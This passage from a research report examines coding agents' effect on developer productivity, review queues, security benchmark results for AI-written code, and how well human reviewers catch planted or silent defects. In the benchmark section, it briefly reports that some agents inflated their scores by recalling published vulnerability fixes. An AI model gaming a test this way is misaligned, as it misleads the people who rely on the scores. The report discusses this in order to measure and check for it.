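| First trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Second trial, 10 developers from the first | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR considers the new data unreliable because many of the developers who gain most from AI no longer want to take part. Participants had to do about half of their tasks without AI, and the pay had dropped from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of them said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours without it.

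Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but two hours each with an agent. If the developer submits all ten to the trial, AI cuts the total from 56 hours to 20, but if they leave out the two long ones, the trial shows no saving.

In METR's trial, one developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without AI, and others found it hard to report their hours because they worked on something else while an agent ran. METR concludes that AI probably saved developers more time than it estimated, but that the data are very weak evidence of how much more. The tools in the trial are now about a year old.

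As agents improve, the time needed to check their work may fall more slowly than the number of mistakes they make. *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding* (Galiani, López and Sosa, 2026) compared agents with chatbots on statistical programs for economists. The agents removed almost all the "loud" failures, in which a program crashes or leaves out a result, but only about half of the "silent" ones, in which the program runs normally and gives a wrong number. Most of the remaining failures were therefore silent, and to find them somebody has to check programs that seem to work.

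### What company records measure

Most other figures come from companies that sell tools or services to software teams. These figures cover far more work than METR's trials, but nobody assigned the use of AI at random, so differences between AI-written and other code may come from the kind of work or team.

LinearB's *Software Engineering Benchmarks Report ‘26* (2026) covers 8.1 million pull requests from about 4,800 teams. LinearB sells software that measures and automates engineering work, including an AI reviewer. The report measures pickup time and the time from the start of review to the merge, both as elapsed time. The table shows the 75th percentiles, so a quarter of pull requests had higher values.

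| Who wrote the pull request | Lines changed | Pickup time | Start of review to merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A coding agent | 293 | 17 h 35 min | 6 h 22 min |
| A developer with AI help | 408 | 8 h 16 min | 3 h 14 min |
| A developer without AI | 157 | 3 h 21 min | 4 h 12 min |

In LinearB's figures, pull requests by agents were the slowest both to be picked up for review and to be finished once review began. The difference was more than 14 hours in pickup time and about two hours after the review began. LinearB describes AI-written pull requests as slow to start and fast to finish, which fits only those that developers wrote with AI help.

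Reviewers may put off agents' pull requests because they are hard to read, but LinearB also suggests that teams often give agents low-priority jobs and that there may be no colleague pressing for the result. Teams merged 32.7% of agents' pull requests within 30 days, against 84.4% of those that people wrote by hand. Any time reviewers spend on the other two-thirds of agents' pull requests produces no merged code, and a measure that ends at the merge leaves that time out.

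Faros, which sells a platform for tracking engineering work, followed 22,000 developers over two years for its *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026). For each team, it compared the two quarters in which the fewest developers used AI with the two in which the most did. The median wait for a first review rose by 157%. Average time in review rose by 200%, and the median rose by 442%.

These are also clock times, which Faros takes mainly from the systems where teams record the status of each task. A pull request left "in review" overnight gains hours while the reviewer sleeps, so the figures don't mean that people read for five times as long. The average pull request did have 51% more lines, and reviewers or AI tools left 25% more comments on each. Since AI use mostly grew over those two years, the comparison also reflects other changes at the same companies, such as in staffing or the kind of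 product they were building.

CircleCI runs automated builds and tests for other companies. Developers usually work on a change in a separate copy of the code, called a feature branch, and merge it into the main branch when it's ready. CircleCI's *The 2026 State of Software Delivery* (2026), which uses data from September 2025, found that the median team ran 15% more builds and tests on feature branches than a year before, but 7% fewer on the main branch. The company attributes this to difficulty reviewing and integrating AI-written code. Among the busiest 5% of teams, main-branch runs rose 26%. CircleCI's later *2026 Q2 State of Software Delivery Report* (2026) found that growth on feature branches was 7.7%, while activity on the main branch was flat.

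Bowley objects in *More code, less delivery* that these runs are neither features nor deployments. An agent that reruns its tests five times adds five runs to the count without finishing any more work. CircleCI doesn't measure reading time, pickup time or time to merge. Its figures fit a shortage of reviewers, but they would look much the same if more changes were failing their tests.

LeadDev, which publishes articles and runs conferences for engineering managers, surveyed its audience about AI-driven releases. In its *Use of AI has us creating more code than we can review* (2026), 29% of respondents said reviews take longer with AI, 24% reported saving time and 47% saw no change. Some may have been thinking of reviewing AI-written code and others of using AI to review. In a survey by Harness, a company that sells software-delivery tools, 81% of developers said they now spend more time on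 review, according to ITPro's *AI might help speed up software development*. Both results could be right, because a developer who reviews twice as many changes at the same speed spends twice as long reviewing. Both surveys are weak evidence of the hours spent, because developers can misjudge their own time. METR's first group of developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

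### How a review queue grows

Waits can multiply even if each review takes exactly as long as before. In the simplest model of a queue, changes arrive at random at an average rate of *a* per day, and the team can review an average of *c* per day. Then

*average time from submission to the end of review = 1 / (c − a).*

Suppose a team can review 10 changes in an eight-hour day, which means 48 minutes of review for each.

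| Changes arriving per day | Average time until the review ends |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1 h 36 min |
| 8 | 4 h |
| 9 | 1 working day |
| 9.5 | 2 working days |
| 9.9 | 10 working days |
| 10 or more | No limit: the queue keeps growing |

Going from 5 changes a day to 9.5 means 90% more work but ten times the delay. A queue forms even when the team has time to spare overall, because changes come in bursts and reviewers can't use a quiet morning to review changes that arrive in the afternoon. When arrivals are close to capacity, there are too few quiet periods to clear the backlog. A small increase in capacity then shortens the delay considerably. If the team with 9.5 arrivals a day could review 12.5 instead of 10, the average delay would fall from two days to 2 hours 40 minutes.

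Larger changes have the same effect as more changes. If pull requests grow by 51%, as they did in the Faros data, and reading time grows in proportion, the team's capacity drops from 10 a day to about 6.6. If 5 pull requests still arrive each day, the average delay triples to about five hours. If 8 arrive each day, the team can no longer keep up.

Review queues can also grow while output rises. By Little's law, the average number of items in a queue equals the rate at which they pass through it multiplied by the average time each one stays. Developers in the Faros data merged 16% more pull requests, and the average pull request spent three times as long in review. If both figures cover the same work, about three and a half times as many pull requests were in review at any moment, on average.

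Real queues don't grow forever. Authors hold back work, teams abandon old pull requests, and reviewers hurry, which may mean that they miss more.

### Why much more code leads to few extra releases

A team could accept longer queues if it released far more software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) covers more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where many teams store and review code. The MIT and Wharton economists combined public records with Microsoft's internal data on who had started using which AI tools. They compared each new user with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, rather than with a current non-user, because many supposed non-users were by then using AI privately.

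Developers who adopted supervised AI agents wrote 741% more lines of code and opened 65% more pull requests, but their projects had only 20% more releases. With the effects of autocomplete, supervised agents and agents that work alone combined, developers produced about 17 times as many lines, 2.5 times as many pull requests and 1.3 times as many releases.

Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a "weak-link" model, in which each stage of production combines the previous stage's output with fresh effort. Lines become files, files become pull requests, and pull requests become a release. The final gain depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another. A taxi firm that doubles its cars but hires no more drivers carries hardly any more passengers, because the elasticity between cars and drivers is close to zero. Demirer and colleagues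 estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between code from the earlier stages and the human effort that follows, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for people's time.

With that elasticity, if the supply of code grows by a factor *A* and later human effort stays the same, the output of the next stage grows by a factor of

*[θ × A⁻³ + (1 − θ)]^(−1/3),*

where θ is the percentage rise in output from the first 1% of extra code. Taking θ as 0.5 for illustration gives these gains at a single stage:

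| Supply of code | Extra output, elasticity 0.25 | Extra output, elasticity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 21% | 41% |
| Grows fivefold | 26% | 124% |
| Becomes unlimited | 26% | Unlimited |

At 0.25, doubling the code brings most of the possible gain, and going beyond a fivefold increase adds almost nothing. Later stages shrink the gain further. This calculation doesn't account for developers using the time they save on writing to review one another's work, which would raise the cap.

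The data don't show that code review alone is the bottleneck, because people also have to decide what to build, fit changes together and prepare a release. A project can put more changes into each release without releasing more often, so a count of releases may miss part of the gain. Demirer and colleagues also looked for benefits to users in four app marketplaces. They found more new apps but no increase in the apps' total use, and their data leave out most software that companies build for internal use.

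Amdahl's law, which engineers first used to predict the benefit of faster computer hardware, makes the same point with simpler assumptions. If writing takes up a share *p* of the work and becomes *s* times as fast while everything else stays the same, then

*overall speed-up = 1 / [(1 − p) + p/s].*

The blogger Dubach says writing code makes up 25 to 35% of software development. The hypothetical feature below takes 40 hours of work, 30% of which is writing code.

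| Case | Writing | Review | Everything else | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 12 h | 8 h | 20 h | 40 h | None |
| Writing ten times as fast | 1.2 h | 8 h | 20 h | 29.2 h | 27% |
| Instant writing | 0 h | 8 h | 20 h | 28 h | 30% |
| Writing ten times as fast, review doubles | 1.2 h | 16 h | 20 h | 37.2 h | 7% |

Once writing is ten times as fast, making it instant saves only another 1.2 hours. Doubling the review time cancels most of the time saved, and if review took more than 18.8 hours, the team would finish sooner by writing the feature by hand. A team can save more time if agents also shorten the 20 hours of other work, for instance by tracking down the cause of a bug.

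### Evidence of larger gains

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, studied 41 core contributors to the public codebase of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. These engineers might be expected to get the most out of agents. For each merged pull request, Epoch used three language models to estimate how long an experienced engineer who knew the codebase would need to make the same change without AI. It took the middle of the three estimates and spread those hours over the days the contributor had worked on the change.

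In the second quarter of 2026, 8% of these working days produced changes worth more than 24 hours of unaided work, which no engineer could have done by hand in a day. The share was 2% a year earlier, but that was only about two of 101 working days. The rise is clearer from the third quarter of 2025, when the share was 0.7% of 422 days, to the second quarter of 2026, when it was 8.2% of 844 days.

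Epoch treats the estimates as an upper limit on the time saved, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built it differently. The three models' estimates mostly ranked the changes in the same order of size, but for the median pull request the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. The study had no comparison group working without AI. Epoch also told the models to ignore delays from code review, and the author's total doesn't include the time a colleague spends reading the code.

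These results are compatible with the smaller gains found elsewhere. Even in the latest quarter, on about three-quarters of working days, the contributors merged work that would have taken less than 12 hours without AI. Epoch counts merged changes, and Demirer and colleagues also found much larger gains in merged changes than in releases. METR's second trial may have missed gains like those on the most productive days, because developers held back the tasks best suited to AI.

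### Review in larger codebases

The line counts used to plan reviews cover only the changed code, but a reviewer may also need to know what already exists elsewhere. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, measured how often review comments draw on this knowledge. In one example, an agent changed some documentation, and the reviewer suggested highlighting a different function, already defined in a file the agent hadn't touched.

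Farrag checked 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests from 2,034 codebases and found that 6.5% named existing code outside the change. The odds of such a comment were 1.35 times as high for every tenfold increase in the number of code files in the codebase. For example, if 5% of comments named outside code in a codebase with 100 files, about 6.6% would do so in one with 1,000. The odds rose mainly among codebases with up to about 3,000 files, and the data on larger ones were too imprecise to show whether the increase continued.

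This suggests that reviewers need somewhat wider knowledge as a codebase grows, which lends some support to marginalia_nu's view that checking matters more in big codebases. But Farrag found a similar pattern for pull requests by people, and no robust evidence that agents' changes were different. The automatic method also missed many references, so 6.5% is probably too low. The study counts comments, so it doesn't show how much longer review takes as a codebase grows. A reviewer might spend half an hour searching for an existing function and leave no comment, or remember it at once and mention it in ten seconds.

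### Who pays for the checking

Using an agent can save a team time overall while shifting work from author to reviewer. Suppose a change would take its author four hours to write by hand and a colleague half an hour to review. With an agent, the author spends one hour and the colleague needs two, because the change is bigger and the author can explain less of it. The team saves an hour and a half overall because the author works three hours less, but the reviewer works an hour and a half more.

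Now suppose the author spends only 15 minutes and passes on the agent's work unread, and the colleague needs four and a half hours to sort it out. The team is worse off than if the author had written the code by hand, but the author has saved even more time than before. Authors who judge the agent by how much of their own time it saves will think it's a success.

METR's first trial gives weak evidence of this transfer. According to Becker and colleagues, developers submitted 47% more lines of code for each hour they had expected a task to take when the task was done with AI than when it was done without. Developers spent about as long revising their code after review in both cases, but the trial didn't measure how long reviewers spent reading the extra lines.

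In a company, people who review code usually submit their own changes too, and a manager can step in if the burden becomes too uneven. Open-source projects have less protection because anyone can send in a change, and the maintainers who check it, often volunteers, may never hear from the sender again. Farrag cites work by Baltes and colleagues on forum discussions in which developers describe poor AI contributions as shifting work from contributors to reviewers. He also cites a study by Song and colleagues, which found that open-source projects received more contributions after adopting GitHub Copilot but spent more time on coordination.

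The cost to a maintainer depends heavily on how many submissions are any good:

*checking time per useful submission = checking time per submission ÷ share that are useful.*

If each submission takes 20 minutes to assess and half are useful, the maintainer spends 40 minutes for each useful one. If only one in twenty is useful, the time per useful one rises to 6 hours 40 minutes. Senders can now produce a submission in minutes, so they have little reason to hold back the bad ones.

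The maintainers of curl, a free data-transfer program that many other products rely on, had this problem with security reports. The project ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting real security flaws. Language models made it easy to write a convincing report of a flaw that didn't exist, and the maintainers had to investigate each one before rejecting it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads curl, ended the bounty at the end of January 2026 because these reports were taking too much of the team's time. This removed the financial incentive to send bad reports, but each report that still arrived took just as long to check.

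## How often is AI-written code insecure before anyone checks it?

Code can do exactly what its user asked for and still be insecure. For the shop's invoice page, an agent might write:

```python
@app.get("/invoices/<number>")
@login_required
def show_invoice(number):
    return db.find_invoice(number=number)
```

This is the flaw described earlier, with no check on who owns the invoice. A safe version changes only the last line:

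```python
    return db.find_invoice(number=number, owner=current_user.id)
```

A developer who logs in and opens their own invoice in a browser won't see any difference between the two versions.

### Why models leave out the safe line

One reason AI-written code is insecure is that prompts rarely mention security. A developer who asks for a page where customers can download invoices describes what the page should do, but rarely mentions what an attacker might try. In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents 450 tasks whose descriptions never mentioned security. One task was to rebuild a service that imports uploaded files in YAML, a common format for settings and data. The description didn't say how to read the files. Kimi-K3 used the default mode of a standard YAML reader, which lets an uploaded file create objects of any type inside the program,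 a well-known way to attack it. The agent wrote 33 checks of its own, and its code passed all 14 hidden functional tests but failed all four hidden security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol used the reader's safe mode.

Models also learn from public code, which is full of insecure patterns. *Human-Written vs. AI-Generated Code* (Cotroneo, Improta and Liguori, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which removing low-quality functions from the training data improved the code a model wrote. Security experts working with Wu and colleagues examined 120 failed attempts and found that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including its vulnerability. Wu and colleagues suspect that training makes this worse, because developers mostly train agents to pass tests and seldom to anticipate an attacker.

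The third cause is that an agent may not see the whole system. A program may need to clean a piece of text before displaying it, depending on where the text came from, and that may be clear only from another file. But seeing or writing more of the system doesn't reliably solve this. Wu and colleagues had agents fill in a function, write a whole file, or rebuild a large part of a codebase. The agents that rebuilt the most code produced secure, working results at least as often as those that filled in a function. The researchers think the code surrounding a missing piece may lead an agent to repeat the original design.

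### Veracode's test of four known flaws

The most widely quoted figures come from Veracode, a company that sells tools for finding security flaws. Its researchers wrote 80 small tasks for the *GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Each task is a function with a piece missing and a comment describing what that piece should do. Each gap has at least one secure solution and at least one insecure one. The tasks cover four kinds of flaw in four programming languages, with five tasks for each combination.

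Veracode ran its own static analysis tool on each completed function. The company chose to test for flaws that the tool detects accurately, so that nobody had to check the results by hand. It didn't test whether the code worked, but when it manually checked a small sample, it found hardly any functions that were secure only because they didn't work.

The 11 models in the summer 2026 edition produced a secure solution 56% of the time on average, compared with 55% in the first report a year earlier. The best, GPT-5.5, reached 68%, and six of the 11 were between 50% and 53%. Almost all of the code compiled. The results varied far more by kind of flaw than by model. The averages below cover all the models in Veracode's series, including older ones.

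| Flaw | What an attacker can do | Secure solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weak cryptography | Break outdated encryption | 87% |
| SQL injection | Enter text that the database runs as a command | 83% |
| Cross-site scripting | Plant code that runs in other visitors' browsers | 15% |
| Log injection | Write false entries into the program's records | 12% |

A model can avoid SQL injection by always writing database queries in one safe way. Avoiding cross-site scripting or log injection without cleaning all text requires information about which text came from a user, and Veracode's tasks show the model only a single function. Some of these failures therefore come from the design of the test. An agent with access to the codebase could look up where the text came from, though it might not do so.

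Veracode built every task in its test around an opportunity to make a known mistake. Many real changes, such as a new colour for a button, offer none, so the 44% doesn't apply to AI-written changes in general. The test also covers raw models, without the tools and checks that surround an agent. But it looks for only four kinds of flaw, and a missing ownership check isn't one of them, so a function that passes can still leak every invoice in the shop.

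In October, Veracode (2026) reported an average score of 62%, with Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6-Sol sharing first place at 73%. It gave the previous high as 68%, but Veracode (2025) had reported 72% for GPT-5 Mini. If the test still has 80 tasks, the best score has risen by about one task in a year. The average has risen more, but it now covers 18 models instead of 11, so part of the rise could come from the choice of models. Vonk (2026), in *AI-written code is getting safer, mostly where it was easy*, compared the July and October results by type of flaw. Scores for weak cryptography and SQL injection had hardly changed, and the score for cross-site scripting had risen from 15% to 18%.

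### Benchmarks that attack the finished program

Monperrus relied partly on rising SWE-bench scores when he argued that agents no longer need human reviewers. The systematic review *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) points out that SWE-bench and similar benchmarks check only whether code is correct. Other benchmarks also test whether the code withstands an attack. In *BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025), models write the server side of web applications from scratch, in 392 tasks based on 28 scenarios, and the code is then tested with exploits written by experts.

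*Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents SusVibes, a benchmark of 186 feature requests from open-source projects where human programmers had originally responded with vulnerable code. Using Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, the agent SWE-Agent produced working code for 57% of the requests, but only 11.8% of the requests got code that was also secure. About four in five of its working solutions were therefore insecure.

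The security company Endor Labs maintains an extended version of SusVibes and tests new agents on it. Haynes (2026), in *Better models are making agent patch review more expensive, not less*, reports these results from September:

| Agent and model | Works | Works and is secure | Share of working code that is insecure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Fable 5.0 | 60.3% | 19.6% | 68% |
| Claude Code, Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
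| Claude Code, Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 37.4% | 57% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 59% |

Secure and insecure code can differ very little. One task that Fable 5.1 solved involved a flaw in Vyper, a compiler for a programming language, that let a program write outside the memory set aside for a list. The secure version copies the data, then records its length. Haynes says that swapping those two steps brings the flaw back, yet every functional test in the project still passes.

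Fable 5.1 produced 156 working patches, of which 67 were secure, and a team would have to check all 156 to find out which ones. Haynes assumes half an hour of review per patch at $100 an hour, which comes to $7,800, compared with $672 for the model's own work. The half-hour is a guess, and it is not much time to find a flaw like Vyper's.

LSCBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues released in October, is built from 150 real vulnerabilities in seven programming languages, mostly taken from public records. The researchers removed the affected code at three scales, from a function to a large part of the codebase, and asked agents to rewrite it. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and tried the original attack on the running program. Depending on the model, between 73.6% and 91.3% of the answers worked. Claude Fable 5 did best on security, but its code was both working and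 secure in only 25.1% of tasks. None of the six models produced working, secure code for 252 of the 450 tasks. Agents that took more steps did no better.

Across all six models, the agents did best on memory errors, writing secure, working code in 34% of those tasks. The fix for such errors is often a check on the size of a piece of data. The rate was 18% for access control, the category that includes the invoice flaw, and under 1% for tasks in which the program had to withhold sensitive information. A careful programmer adds a size check out of habit, but nobody can tell from the code which customers may see which data unless the rule is written there.

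These percentages don't show that agents are worse than people. The tasks in SusVibes and LSCBench all come from places where a person had written a vulnerability, so the original human code would score zero on security. LSCBench also favours vulnerabilities that took large or complicated fixes. An agent that gets 25% of these tasks right has avoided a quarter of the mistakes that people made in them. Neither benchmark measures how often agents write vulnerabilities where people wrote secure code.

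Agents can also distort the scores by recalling published fixes, since the vulnerabilities and their repairs are public. *Recall not reasoning* (Compagna, 2026), from Endor Labs, reports that some agents scored points this way. The company now checks for recall, and it flagged 16 of GPT-6 Astra's solutions but cleared them all (Compagna, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra on Codex*).

### What a security instruction changes

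Asking a model for secure code can improve the results. Wu and colleagues reran four of their models with a sentence added to the prompt asking for code that was secure and free of plausible vulnerabilities. GPT-5.6-Sol's share of secure, working answers rose from 24.7% to 46.2%. Two other models gained about 16 percentage points each, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. The code worked about as often as before.

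Those gains are large for one added sentence, and they mean that the models could often write the secure version but didn't unless asked. The sentence helped least with flaws that depend on an unwritten rule, such as what information a page may reveal. A general instruction to be secure doesn't include the rule that an invoice belongs to one customer, so the developer has to state it.

Zhao and colleagues found in 2025 that adding hints about possible vulnerabilities to the feature request did not solve the problem. Their older models and different tasks may explain why their result differs from that of the newer experiment, but most answers remained insecure even in the newer one. Endor Labs already tells its agents to follow security best practices, so Fable 5.1 achieved its 37.4% with a general instruction of this kind.

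### Is human code any safer?

In 2025, Cotroneo and colleagues came close to a fair comparison of human and AI code. They collected human-written functions from more than 17,000 GitHub projects, had ChatGPT, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen-Coder each write the same functions from their written descriptions, and ran the same static analysis tool on all the code. In a dataset of over 500,000 samples, the models on average produced about 5,000 more vulnerable samples than people did in Python, and about 18,000 more in Java. The models' flaws were also more often high-risk types, such as passwords written into the code.

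The same three researchers extended the study in *What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026), which adds the language C and covers 787,562 pairs of human and AI functions. In Python and Java, the models' code again produced more security warnings, and more severe ones. In C, the human code had more high-severity warnings. C programmers have to manage memory by hand, and mistakes there are a common source of serious vulnerabilities.

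The comparison also depends on whether flaws are counted per function or per line. The models' functions were about half as long as the human ones, so an equal number of flaws per function would mean about twice as many per line. The models' code may be shorter partly because it leaves out lines that handle errors and unusual input.

The models in both studies are now old, and they worked from a description without seeing the codebase. The human-written functions came from public projects, where colleagues may already have fixed some flaws. Improta and colleagues also tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, on 600 tasks, and about a third of its answers triggered security warnings. However, they chose those tasks from the ones most likely to cause problems, so that isn't the model's normal rate. It is still unknown whether a current agent writes less secure code than a competent developer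 working on the same codebase.

Data from working teams show the same pattern as the Python and Java results, though the cause is less certain. TechRadar's *AI-generated code contains more bugs and errors than human output* reports that CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, found an average of 10.83 issues in pull requests made with AI and 6.45 in human ones. Security issues were 1.57 times as common in the AI pull requests. Size could explain the whole difference, since in LinearB's data, pull requests written with AI help changed 2.6 times as many lines as those written without it. If CodeRabbit's pull requests differed that much, the AI ones had fewer issues per line.

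TechRadar's *AI is creating code faster* cites 2025 figures from the security company Apiiro that show 76% fewer syntax errors and over 60% fewer logic bugs in AI-written code, but a 322% rise in paths that let a user gain unauthorized privileges. Without the starting number of such paths, we can't tell how many were added, but the rise fits what Wu and colleagues found about access rules.

### Warnings are not flaws

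Most comparisons of human-written and AI-written code count warnings from static analysis, which flags some harmless code and misses some dangerous code. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 human-written functions contain a real flaw, compared with 40 of every 1,000 AI-written functions. Suppose also that the tool catches 80% of the real flaws and wrongly flags 5% of the sound functions.

| Author | Flawed functions | Real flaws flagged | False alarms | Total warnings |
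|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20 | 16 | 49 | 65 |
| Model | 40 | 32 | 48 | 80 |

The model's code has twice as many flaws but only 23% more warnings. Warning counts can also differ when the number of flaws is the same. If both authors had 20 flawed functions, but the model's repetitive style set off false alarms in 8% of sound functions instead of 5%, its code would get 94 warnings and the human's would get 65. Benchmarks that attack the running program avoid this problem, so their results are more trustworthy for the flaws they cover. But they take a lot of work to build, so they cover hundreds of tasks, while static analysis can cover hundreds of thousands.

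Figures also become less reliable as people repeat them. An IBM article reports that AI-written pull requests have 2.74 times as many security issues as human-written ones and 1.7 times as many issues overall. The overall figure matches CodeRabbit's, but the security figure is far above the 1.57 that TechRadar gives. *AI-Generated Code Is Still Insecure (and Getting Faster)* (Trent, 2026) repeats a ratio of about 2.7 and traces it to articles citing Veracode, whose main test doesn't compare models with people.

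Trent also discusses research by Google's threat intelligence group on vulnerabilities discovered by AI, which does not measure how severe the flaws in AI-written code are. Google looked at vulnerabilities disclosed between January and August 2026. Of those that AI had probably discovered, 50% allowed an attacker to run code on the victim's machine remotely, compared with 26% of the rest. People may have written most of the code containing those vulnerabilities, and Google attributes part of the difference to researchers pointing their AI tools at critical systems.

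### Leaked passwords and invented packages

Programs often need a password or key to use another service, and anyone who can read the code can use a key left in it. The IBM article cites a 2026 report by GitGuardian, which scans code for such secrets. In the report, changes made with the help of Claude Code exposed secrets more than twice as often as changes made by people alone. Less experienced developers may use agents more, so the agent may not account for the whole difference. Exposed secrets are also among the easier problems to catch, since automatic scanners can recognise many keys by their format.

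Models sometimes recommend software packages that don't exist. An attacker can publish a malicious package under the invented name for developers to install, which is called slopsquatting. Trent describes a 2025 study by Spracklen and colleagues, who tested 16 models and found that 19.7% of the packages the models recommended did not exist. For commercial models, the rate was about 5.2%. When the researchers repeated the prompts, 43% of the invented names came back every time, so an attacker could predict them. The models tested are now old. A current agent that tries to install a missing package gets an error and can correct itself, but if an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds.

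### Flaws per change, and the effect of newer models

To estimate the number of dangerous flaws in an ordinary change, which is one of the terms in the formula for released flaws, a team needs two figures:

*flawed share of changes = share that offer a chance to make a dangerous mistake × share of those in which the agent makes it.*

The benchmarks measure how often AI-written code is insecure when a task allows a dangerous flaw, but not how often such tasks come up. The insecure share was 38% in Veracode's latest test and 57% for Fable 5.1's working patches. In LSCBench, about 72% of GPT-5.6-Sol's working answers were insecure, or 47% when the prompt included the extra sentence about security. How many changes allow a dangerous flaw depends on the software. If one in ten does, rates of 38% to 72% mean that roughly four to seven of every 100 changes contain such a flaw before anyone checks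 them. The number could be close to zero for a team that mostly edits text and layout, and several times higher for one that works on payments and logins. The benchmark tasks are also harder than most, which would make all of these estimates too high.

With newer models, a smaller share of working code is insecure. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 running in Claude Code produced working code for 78.2% of the tasks in Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark* and secure, working code for 10.6%, so 86% of its working code was insecure. By September the figure for Fable 5.1 was 57%, a third lower, but the comparison is rough because Endor Labs revised its grading during the year. In the September results, the latest Fable and GPT models each had an insecure share about a sixth lower than their predecessors. Fable 5.1 did no better than Opus 5 on this measure, and its lead came from producing working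 code more often.

Greater output can cancel these gains. If the flaw rate falls by a sixth but a team merges a fifth more changes of the same kind, the number of flaws before checking stays the same. Even the larger drop since March would not offset an increase in pull requests like the 65% that Demirer and colleagues found among developers who adopted supervised agents.

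## Do human reviewers find the flaws?

How many of these flaws reach users depends on the share that reviewers catch. To measure that share for human reviewers, researchers need code with known flaws, so they usually plant some. Most experiments with planted security flaws used human-written code and predate coding agents. Newer research mostly records how reviewers treat AI-written code, such as how long they look at it and how often they approve it. Few studies measure whether reviewers find its flaws.

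### Planted vulnerabilities in human-written code

In an experiment published in 2013, researchers hired 30 developers to check a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. None found all seven. More experienced developers didn't necessarily do better, and developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more that didn't exist.

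In everyday work, many reviewers don't look for security flaws. When Braz and Bacchelli (2022) asked developers what they focus on during code review, only 9 mentioned security, although 105 of the developers worked on security-sensitive software. Once the researchers brought up security, 111 said they always considered it.

In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested whether a reminder helps reviewers find flaws. They asked 150 developers to review 160 lines of Java code that registered new users for a web service. If a database error occurred, the code wrote the user's email address and unencrypted password to a log file. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly. Each developer received one of four sets of instructions.

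| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged password | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code | 33 | 3% | 21% |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 46% | 61% |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 46% | 57% |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this code | 41 | 46% | 68% |

Asking for a security review raised the success rate from 12% to 54%, counting both flaws together, and neither checklist significantly improved on that. This is about a four-and-a-half-fold increase. Braz and colleagues describe the instructed reviewers as eight times as likely to find a vulnerability, but that figure is a ratio of odds.

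The only uninstructed reviewer who noticed the logged password worked at a bank that warns its staff about this mistake. Others who missed it said they had been thinking about structure and readability. Reviewers who missed the weak scrambling mostly said they lacked the knowledge to spot it, which a reminder can't fix. Two security engineers who tried the task beforehand found both flaws.

More than half of the reviewers who were looking for security problems still missed the logged password. If their misses were independent, two of these reviewers would have a 71% chance of finding it between them, but independence is unlikely when reviewers have the same gaps in their knowledge. In an earlier experiment, 60 participants couldn't find the vulnerability in a program that failed to check its input properly, even after the researchers told them it was there.

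The participants in *Less is More* were volunteers reading a short piece of unfamiliar code. At work they would know the system better, but they would also have to read more code in less time. Neither planted flaw depended on an unwritten rule, such as who may see an invoice, so the experiment doesn't show how often reviewers catch that kind of mistake.

### Silent mistakes in an agent's code

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a coding agent. Each of 36 participants used it to write six short Python functions. The researchers arranged for two of the agent's solutions to be correct, two to fail the supplied tests, and two to pass the tests despite a defect. These silent defects broke a less obvious requirement or gave a wrong result for an unusual input. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic behaviour, and they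 could read the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

The programmers fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, though some of the extra time may have gone into the repair. Those who succeeded also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. A manager who judges reviewers by visible activity could therefore reward the less successful ones.

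Halfway through, the researchers showed participants how their first three solutions had done. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects before this and 51% afterwards, though practice may explain part of the gain. A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a failed test, but 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, but the numbers are small.

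These were ordinary programming mistakes in single functions, and most participants were intermediate programmers. Nobody reviewed human-written code for comparison, so the experiment can't show whether people miss more in a model's code than in a colleague's, as Depierre suspects.

*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) examined whether reviewers behave differently when they believe a model wrote the code. The researchers tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners reading four Python files. Humans had written all of the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as AI-generated and varied which ones they labelled.

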